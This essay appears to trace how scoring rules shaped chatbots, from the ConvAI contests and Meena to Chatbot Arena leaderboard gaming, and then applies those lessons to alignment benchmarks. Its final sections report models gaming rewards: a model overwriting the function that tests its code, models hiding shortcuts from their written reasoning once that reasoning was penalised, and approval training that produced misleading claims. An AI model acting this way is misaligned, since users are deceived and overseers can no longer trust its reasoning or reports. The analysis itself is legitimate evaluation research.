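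The profile test also had a weakness, because programs often recited their profile sentences almost word for word, which made their profiles easy to recognize but made the programs dull to talk to. Judges identified Hugging Face's profile 98 percent of the time, slightly more often than they identified a real person's, and ADAPT Centre's 93 percent of the time.

Members of the two leading teams later compared two ways of feeding the profile and the conversation into the same language model. In *Large-Scale Transfer Learning for Natural Language Generation*, Golovanov, Kurbanov and colleagues (2019) found that the two versions had similar automatic scores, but one reused more words from the conversation and the other reused more from the profile. A human partner might well notice whether the system was responding to what they had said or talking about its own profile.

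### Public testing

The organizers also let volunteers chat with the programs on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Many of these conversations were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions, although this should have been the most realistic test. In one, a person typed little except "Bye" over and over, the program asked "What video games?" at one point, and the person gave it five out of five. A friendly and mostly coherent chat about dogs and hockey got four.

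The organizers had no systematic way to separate the good conversations from the bad, so they discarded all the volunteers' ratings. That was probably right, but it made the result depend entirely on people who were paid to finish a short conversation. Amazon's Alexa Prize drew a similarly unruly public, but it had hundreds of thousands of ratings to average.

Conversation length would not have fixed the problems with the volunteer data. The organizers found that very short conversations were more likely to get the lowest score, but otherwise a conversation of any length was about equally likely to get any score.

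### Changing one habit at a time

The ConvAI2 finalists differed in so many ways that nobody could be sure which habits had lowered their scores. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues took a single program and varied its habits separately. They tested 28 versions, each with more than 100 crowdworkers, using the PersonaChat task and ConvAI2's question about enjoyment, which they called engagingness. They also asked about seven other qualities, including whether the partner seemed to be a bot or a human.

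The researchers controlled the program in two ways. In the first, they labeled the training examples with the habit they wanted to vary, so that the program learned to follow the label. A setting of 7, for example, meant that it should ask a question in about 70 percent of its replies. In the second, they left the trained program unchanged and added a bonus or a penalty to certain words as it wrote.

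Penalizing repetition made by far the biggest difference. In the original version, 47 percent of the word pairs in the program's messages had already appeared in its earlier ones, compared with 5 percent for people. The penalty cut the program's share to under 1 percent, and its engagingness score rose from 2.29 to 2.82, compared with 3.04 for people. The margin of error on each score is roughly 0.1, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

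The penalty applied only while the program was writing and did not change the underlying network, so the network's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts other people's words, stayed the same. See and colleagues estimated that the network would have come fourth in ConvAI2 on the automatic scores, which would not have reflected the change that mattered most to the people talking to it.

The results for questions were much less clear. All the versions in this table also had the penalty on repetition.

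| Replies containing a question | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.84 | 2.46 |
| 17% | 2.88 | 2.46 |
| 49% | 2.88 | 2.40 |
| 66% | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| 80% | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 2.19 |
| People (29%) | 3.04 | 3.35 |

The number of questions seems to have made little difference until the program asked one in nearly every reply, and even then only 12 percent of workers said it asked too many. See and colleagues conclude that asking questions in 66 percent of replies is the most engaging. That version did score highest, but its lead over the versions with the closest question rates is about the size of the margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

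This makes the organizers' explanation for Hugging Face's defeat less convincing. The system's questions may have annoyed people because they were unrelated to the conversation, a possibility Dinan and colleagues also mention, rather than because there were so many.

See and colleagues' data also suggest where excessive questions come from. Without any controls, their program asked a question in 6 percent of its replies when it took the most probable word at each step, and in 81 percent when it searched for the most probable whole reply. Perplexity was identical in both cases, so it gave developers no reason to prefer either method and no sign that the choice affected how often the program asked questions.

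The version that asked questions 66 percent of the time scored within 0.05 points of people on engagingness but a full point below them on humanness, where a score of 2 meant "probably a bot". See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot need not be humanlike to be enjoyable. But the task may have made it easier for the program to match people on engagingness, because two strangers playing assigned characters for six turns don't enjoy it much and so set a low standard.

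See and colleagues made the program's replies more specific by giving rarer words a bonus. A moderate bonus made the replies more interesting, but too large a bonus made them nonsensical. The program answered one law student with "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". When the researchers tried to make replies relate more closely to the partner's last message, workers rated the program a slightly worse listener. The researchers suspect that workers mind a slightly nonsensical reply more than a generic one that ignores them. MILABOT's crowdworkers had also given generic replies generous scores.

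The results also depended on how the researchers asked the question. On the four-point scale, the moderately specific version scored only 0.1 points higher for interestingness than the version without the bonus. But when other workers read a conversation from each and chose the more interesting speaker, they picked the specific version 75.5 percent of the time.

### Meena and the bot that said "ok"

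Google's Meena, announced in January 2020, was a much larger chatbot trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) first considered scoring it by whether each reply made sense in context. To test this measure, they built GenericBot, a deliberately useless program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok".

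Judges found 70 percent of GenericBot's replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. A team that optimized for sensibleness alone could have beaten DialoGPT with generic replies that made no attempt at conversation.

Adiwardana and colleagues therefore also asked whether each sensible reply was specific to what the other person said. "That's nice" is not a specific answer to "I love tennis", but "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is. The final score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), is the mean of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific replies. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so it scored (70 + 0)/2 = 35 percent. DialoGPT scored 51 percent, with 39 percent of its replies specific.

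The new question put the two programs in the right order, but the average still heavily rewards bland replies. A perfect GenericBot, whose replies were always sensible but never specific, would score 50 percent and nearly tie with DialoGPT. Older tricks, such as repeating the user's words, might score even higher. When a user says how cute cows are, Meena replies, "Ah, interesting. You like how they are cute, right?" ELIZA could have given much the same reply, which would presumably count as both sensible and specific.

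The score also did not penalize a program for inventing a human life. In one sample, Meena replied that it had been to Fiji once and hoped to move there, and judges marked the reply as sensible and specific, though Meena had not been given a profile with these details. In the live tests, however, Google told the judges that they were talking to a chatbot, so that no program would be rewarded for passing as human.

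In those tests the full version of Meena scored 79 percent and people scored 86. Mitsuku scored 56 and XiaoIce 31, with only 17 percent of XiaoIce's replies specific. The comparison was unfair to XiaoIce, so its result shouldn't be blamed on Microsoft's pursuit of longer conversations. Google's testers shared accounts, which mixed up XiaoIce's record of its user, and they may have used a reduced version of the system.

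Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in SSA, the human score, which also seems to contradict ConvAI2. But those versions were closely related and chose their replies in the same way, while the ConvAI2 programs differed in design and in how they wrote. When Google filtered Meena's replies and adjusted how it chose them, SSA rose from 72 to 79 percent, a gain that perplexity would not have reflected either.

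The method of choosing replies could produce deflection even when nobody had designed it to fool a judge or keep a user talking. Google had Meena's network answer the question "Why do you like the ocean?" in two ways. When the network drew replies at random and kept the most probable, its answers were varied and mostly sensible. When it searched for the most probable reply of all, the top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?"

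### ConvAI3 and useful questions

In the third ConvAI contest, in 2020, a user made a request that could mean several things, and the program had to notice this and ask what the user wanted (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020, *ConvAI3*). Programs got credit for a question if the answer helped, whereas earlier contests had given credit for a counter-question if a judge liked it.

In the first stage, programs rated how much a request needed clarifying, from 1 to 4, then chose a question from a bank written by crowdworkers. The organizers added the question and its recorded answer to the original request, repeated the document search and measured how much the results improved. One measure was the reciprocal of the first relevant document's rank, so a question that moved that document from tenth place to second raised the score from 1/10 to 1/2. A stalling question such as "What do you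 think?" would add no information and leave the results about the same.

A poor question could still score too well. In one example, the request is "What is Fickle Creek Farm", and the program asks whether the user wants to know its location. The user says no and explains that they want to know where to buy the farm's products. The program guesses wrong, but the search would still improve because the user volunteers what they want.

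For the second stage, the organizers planned to test the best programs with real users. Each program would have to decide at every turn whether to answer or ask a question, and the organizers warned entrants to balance "asking too many questions and providing irrelevant answers". Researchers are still working on this decision for language models, as in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which cites the contest.

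Users in the second stage were to rate replies separately for relevance and naturalness, because a program could give relevant replies and still be tiresome. In the organizers' example, a user types only "Zurich zoo". The program asks whether they want the opening hours, and they say no. It then asks whether they want to know how many elephants the zoo has, which happens to be what they wanted. The question is relevant, but a person would have asked what the user wanted to know about the zoo.

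## Public voting between language models, 2023 to 2026

LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, began collecting votes through its website, Chatbot Arena, in April 2023. The site later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. Visitors bring their own questions, whereas the ConvAI organizers had to give people something to talk about, such as a Wikipedia paragraph or an invented character.

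On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and reads answers from two language models, labeled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote straight away for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors use the models for free in return for their votes. The 2019 Loebner contest had also used a public vote, but Chatbot Arena collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in its first nine months (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

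### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every contestant a strength and predicts each result from the difference between two strengths. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

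where R_A and R_B are their ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and the probability is 1/1.56, or 64 percent. A 10-point lead gives only 51.4 percent, so neighbors on the leaderboard can be nearly impossible to tell apart.

The organizers choose the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The site at first used Elo ratings, as chess does, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better estimates. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

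Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' choices. But the average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single answer. Loebner judges had several minutes to catch a program repeating or contradicting itself. A visitor who asks a question without knowing the answer also has to judge partly by how convincing each reply looks.

### What voters reward

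In July 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, came out near the top of the leaderboard. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* described a place anywhere near the top three as unexpected and examined the model's battles, particularly those against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found that GPT-4o-mini wrote in lists with many line breaks and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

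Refusals hurt a model's rating under this rule. If a model would otherwise win half its battles but refuses 5 percent of prompts and loses each time, its win rate falls to 47.5 percent and its rating drops by about 17 points. The drop is the same whether the refusals are needless or sensible. Whalen's judges had also penalized "I don't know".

The best evidence that people overlook mistakes comes from a study outside the site, *Style Over Substance*, in which Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Because the researchers chose the flaws, they did not have to guess why one answer was rated above another.

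Staff at Surge AI, a company that sells data and evaluations, checked 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one example, the winning answer contained an invented line from *The Wizard of Oz*. If that rate of disagreement held for all votes, the public would be about as reliable as random choice, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement Chiang and colleagues found. Perhaps the models had become closer in quality, which made the choices harder. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in concluding that amateurs are poor judges.

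### Controlling for length and formatting

The organizers had noticed the problem too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a way to estimate how much of a model's rating comes from its style. The ordinary calculation predicts a vote from the two models' strengths. The new one adds four differences between the answers: their length and their numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold. In simplified form, with only length included, the log-odds that A wins are

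(β_A − β_B) + γz,

where the βs are the models' strengths, z is the difference in length and γ is what the votes show length to be worth. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), the ratio is 20/60, or 0.33. For 500 and 520 tokens it is 0.02.

Of the four style features, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56 percent of the time. That advantage equals 43 rating points, enough to move a model past several competitors.

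The table shows how some models' ranks changed when LMSYS controlled for length, for formatting and for both.

| Model | Original rank | Length | Formatting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell, the two Claude models rose, and the leader stayed first. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus eight places, compared with two for length alone, although LMSYS calls the effects of formatting secondary. A feature with a small average effect can still greatly change the rank of a model that uses it unusually often or rarely.

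The correction can also be too strong. LMSYS acknowledges that a long answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, and the regression can't separate that benefit from the appeal of length itself. A randomized trial could separate the two, for example by showing visitors long and short versions of the same answer. LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

The language models differ most from the Loebner programs in that an answer that pleases the voter often also helps the voter. Weintraub's PC Therapist had only its manner to offer, so a judge who liked the manner was being fooled. GPT-4o-mini could often answer the question, and someone following a recipe may be better off with a numbered list. This overlap makes it harder to identify the cases where an answer does one but not the other.

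Developers can also switch to a feature that the correction leaves out. By 2025 models seemed more emotionally expressive. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to count emojis and grade an answer's tone from very negative to very positive. They give the same warning, that cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement highlighted a rating of 1417, which put Maverick second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* reports that researchers then found in the small print that the model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", not the one people could download.

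This was not explicitly against the rules. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. In Surge AI's example, somebody asks what time it is. The model could have said in one sentence that it can't know the time without a clock, but it produces several bulleted options with bold text and emojis and no answer.

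LMArena then tested the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had released. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of them months old.

The comparison between Meta's two versions is better evidence that a scoring rule changed a chatbot than most of the evidence from earlier contests. Meta stated what it had optimized, the voters and the rule were the same for both versions, and the versions shared a name and presumably most of their training. The case resembles Julia's contest mode in the early Loebner contests. But Meta did not publish exactly how the versions differed. It also attributed uneven quality in the released models to software that still needed work, so part of the gap may have come from faults in the released version rather than from tuning the other one. Meta denied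 having trained on test sets.

The score was also useless to the people who relied on it. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, had been impressed by the second-place ranking, but told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

### The best of 27

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the experimental Maverick was one of many models tested privately on LMArena. The site let developers test unreleased models under false names, see the results and withdraw any they did not want to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of these models was getting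 fewer battles than its competitors.

Private testing inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good, because one can come out ahead by luck, as probably happened with one of MILABOT's policies in its first live test.

The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. After 1,000 battles between evenly matched models, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11. The highest-rated of 27 equally good variants will on average be 2.0 standard errors, or 22 points, above their true rating. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, ignoring ties and assuming that the variants' errors are independent.

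| Equal variants tested | Average gain, 1,000 votes each | Average gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues found larger gains in a simulation but reported them inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 points for 20.

Researchers also submitted the same model to the real site twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

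### The organizers' reply

Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on a variance that the researchers had chosen themselves and that was unrelated to the site. It calculated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink toward zero as new people voted on the released model. It attributed the difference between the identical copies to noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. It also said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models that year.

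The organizers are right about the size of the effect. Their figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table and far below 100. They are also right that fresh votes gradually remove the inflation. If a model has 1,000 votes from testing and gets 1,000 new ones, the inflation is halved. Their point about the identical copies is weaker. Singh and colleagues chose identical copies so that any difference in score would be noise, which a company can exploit by keeping the higher score.

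The more important disagreement is about variants that really differ. Suppose 27 variants have true ratings that vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. The winner will on average score about 46 points above the group's average. About 11 of those points are luck and would disappear with new votes. The other 35 would remain because voters do prefer that variant. The organizers consider this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Everyone benefits if voters prefer the variant because it is more accurate, but if they prefer it just because it uses more emojis, the company has selected for emojis without anyone deciding to.

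LMArena had first responded that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that this did not address his main concern, which was that companies could try dozens of models and publish only the best result. He argued that this gave them a reason to game the site and kept the public from learning how the other models did.

The two sides also disagreed about who got the most data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. The organizers complained that the researchers credited open models with only 8.8 percent, when the true figure was 40.9 percent. Most of this gap comes from which models are counted as open. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent for models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6 percent.

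### Training on the site's prompts

Visitors' prompts matter because developers can train on them. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt sent to that model, and people often ask the same things. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January 2025.

To test how much such data helped, they trained one small model in three ways, changing only the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena. They then tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of a Llama model. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

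| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score stayed about the same or fell slightly. This suggests that a developer can raise a model's position in this kind of ranking without making the model more knowledgeable.

The organizers objected that no human had voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues' answer was that models' results on Arena-Hard have a 98.6 percent correlation with their results on the site. But that correlation comes from comparing different companies' models, and it may not hold for a model trained on the site's own prompts.

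The flat MMLU result doesn't prove that the training was useless either, because practice on real people's requests may have made the model better at handling them, which MMLU doesn't test. But the site's visitors are not typical. Singh and colleagues note that they are disproportionately software developers, and that one published sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company whose customers want help with contracts would learn little from its model winning there.

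Removing old models can also distort the rankings, because the Bradley-Terry calculation assumes that the contest stays the same. Over time, visitors have asked more questions in Russian and more about programming and mathematics, but a retired model keeps the rating it earned on the old mixture. Singh and colleagues found that the organizers had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though only 47 were on the official list of retired ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

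### New rules and a larger business

The organizers changed several rules. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, the site labeled its model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). A company could avoid the label by testing only 10, which is enough to gain 17 points in the first column of the table. In September the site closed this gap by marking the score of any model it had tested anonymously before release (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*). It also began to publish a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

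Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), address what Meta did. A company can put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the leaderboard and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Companies may still test multiple variants privately, and Arena reports those results only to them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to limit companies to perhaps three variants at a time and to publish every score.

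Meanwhile the research project had become a company. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its annualized revenue from selling evaluations had passed $100 million by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives its valuation in October as $3.1 billion. Neither Loebner nor Amazon made money from the contestants. If the developers Arena ranks are also paying customers, it has a reason to keep them happy, though nothing so far shows that this has affected a ranking.

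Arena has continued to find biases in the votes. In March 2026 it began showing some users who were chatting with a single model two competing answers to their next message. These users tended to favor the answer on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model they had been talking to, although the site did not name the competitors. Arena now corrects for both biases with the same kind of added term it uses for length.

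The public's expectations have changed too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the site's votes to study rising standards, which is possible because voters have judged many fixed model versions over many months. Higher standards need not change the ranking, because voters apply them to both answers, but they could have lowered the Alexa Prize's star ratings, which users gave to one system at a time.

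In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line. It relies less on votes and more on what users do, such as downloading a file the agent made or asking it to try again. This avoids some of the influence of attractive presentation, but one of the new scores, steerability, was flawed. It measured how often a model fixed an error after the user pointed it out, so a model that fixed nine of its ten errors would have scored 90 percent, while one that failed to fix its only error would have scored zero. Arena noticed that the newest models needed fewer corrections and were getting no credit for it, and on September 30 it changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

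## Applying the contests' lessons to alignment benchmarks

Alignment benchmarks test whether an AI system behaves as people want it to, for example by telling the truth, refusing to help with serious crimes and doing its work without cheating. Developers use the scores to compare models and sometimes train models on similar scores, so a badly chosen scoring rule can affect a model much as it affected the contest entrants. Several of the contests' problems have already appeared in these benchmarks.

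### Scores that punish "I don't know"

Whalen thought the Loebner judges of 1995 disliked "I don't know" more than a non sequitur. Most tests of language models also penalize it, though because of how scores are calculated rather than because judges dislike it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions to graders suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

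Under the usual right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than not answering whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. On a benchmark scored this way, even a random date would earn an average of 1/365 of a point more than not answering.

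They propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile at anything above two-thirds.)

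Suppose a test has 100 questions, and two models can each answer 60 correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model responds "I don't know," while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | −20 |
| Says "I don't know" to everything | 0 | 0 |

The bluffer ranks first under the ordinary rule but below a program with no knowledge under the new one. That seems right if a mistake does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The proper ratio depends on the use, and Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but they want it stated so that a model can adjust to it. An auditor could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model answers fewer of them, more accurately, as the threshold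 rises.

Kalai and colleagues argue from mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train one model under both scoring rules, so their work doesn't show how much of the invention in real models comes from the scoring. They also identify a cause that no change of scoring would remove. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, they expect the model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays after its first stage of training. The same difficulty arises with ELIZA's evasions, which were partly due to weak technology. But weak technology explains only why a model doesn't know a birthday, not why later training fails to teach the model to admit it.

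Their most practical suggestion is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, such as tests of programming and mathematics, instead of adding another test for invented facts. The Alexa Prize supports this suggestion, since adding a separate prize for science did not stop teams from pursuing ratings.

### Safety scores that a refusal can satisfy

Many safety tests have the opposite fault, because refusing always earns the best score. If the score is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, a program that replies "I can't help with that" to everything gets 100 percent. That score doesn't distinguish sensible refusals from needless ones, and neither do Chatbot Arena's votes, because voters penalize both.

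Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse, and the test counts this as an error. Used alone, such a test is as easy to beat as one that only measures refusal of harmful requests, since a model that agrees to everything gets a perfect score. The two tests are useful together because a model that always agrees or always refuses will do badly on one of them.

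How a designer combines the scores for harmful and harmless requests also matters. A model that refuses everything scores 100 percent on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Its average of 50 may put it above some models that try to handle both correctly. Google's score for Meena had the same flaw. It averaged two percentages, so the useless GenericBot earned 35 percent. Multiplying the percentages instead would have given both programs zero, while a model that gets 90 percent on each part would still score 81.

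Amazon applied the principle in its Nova AI Challenge of 2025, a university competition that followed the Alexa Prize. Five teams built coding assistants, and five others built programs that tried to get unsafe help from them in conversation. Amazon scored the defenders on usefulness as well as safety, so a team couldn't win with the easiest strategy, an assistant that declined to write code. The usefulness score couldn't ensure that the assistants were useful in ways Amazon didn't measure. Comparing them with assistants the same teams had built for safety alone would help show how much the score changed what teams built.

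### Training for approval

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggested that training a model on approval can make it less honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a version of this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two drafts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personas, who commented on the drafts and chose between them.

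The researchers then trained the model on the drafts that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then compared new messages with the source material and flagged those that were misleading or harmful. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

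| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts also rose for both models. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check the claim against the description. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often can't check the claims in the answers they judge either.

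The paper's summary makes the pattern look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou's error margins come from running the grader three times and don't reflect the limited number of messages. If the messages before and after training are treated as separate samples, only two changes in the table are at least twice their standard error: the near tripling of false posts by Qwen and the fall for Llama.

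A second simulated audience, described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biography, gave mixed results. Misleading pitches again rose by an average of 18 percent and populism by 19 percent, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

Real people agreed with the simulated customers about what was persuasive, preferring the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). But nobody told them which claims were false, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalize made-up claims. The study is good evidence that a model can win more approval while becoming less truthful, but weaker evidence that this usually happens. The silicone case suggests that benchmark designers could take the fairly easy precaution of giving judges the product description.

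### Penalties on what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Developers may be tempted to penalize those signs during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published alongside Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), gives evidence of what can happen when they do. Google analyzed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

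*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results showing that words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 went unmentioned and 89 were mentioned. If the 26 percent rise means 126 shortcuts at the end, about 46 of those went unmentioned and 80 were mentioned, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Someone who watched only the vocabulary would have thought shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter.

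In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is close to the comparison the Loebner Prize never provided, between the same kind of system trained with and without the pressure. The experiment is small, though, and the passage Cheng quotes doesn't give the share of silent shortcuts in the second run.

Penalizing a visible behavior can work when the behavior is itself the problem. When See and colleagues penalized repetition in a chatbot, people enjoyed the conversations much more because the repetition had annoyed them. By contrast, a model's talk of shortcuts does no harm in itself and is useful only as a sign that the model may be cheating, so a developer who trains it away loses that sign without stopping the cheating.

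Some models may be particularly good at leaving things out of their reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet.

### Contestants and trained models

A fair objection is that Weintraub and Hutchens were people who knew they were in a contest and built what they thought the judges would reward. Training adjusts the numbers in a network, and the network need not want to win anything. On this view, stories about cunning programmers are little evidence of how a trained model will behave.

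A system can learn to use a loophole without anyone intending it to. *Steering RL Training* describes a small Qwen model that earned its reward by solving programming problems, but could also earn it by overwriting the function that tested its solutions. The researchers did not tell the model about this loophole or train it on examples, yet it learned to use it in every run they observed, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and then did so 79 percent of the time. They had left the loophole open on purpose, so the result shows how readily a model can learn to use one, but not how often loopholes occur in real training.

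The objection is right that the differences matter, but not all of them make trained models safer. A Loebner entrant had one attempt a year and could have scruples, as Whalen did about non sequiturs. Training rewards whatever worked in thousands of attempts, and in El and Zou's experiment the instruction to be truthful didn't prevent most of the increases. A habit learned in training may also spread to other behavior, whereas PC Therapist's jokes never led to anything else. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in worse ways.

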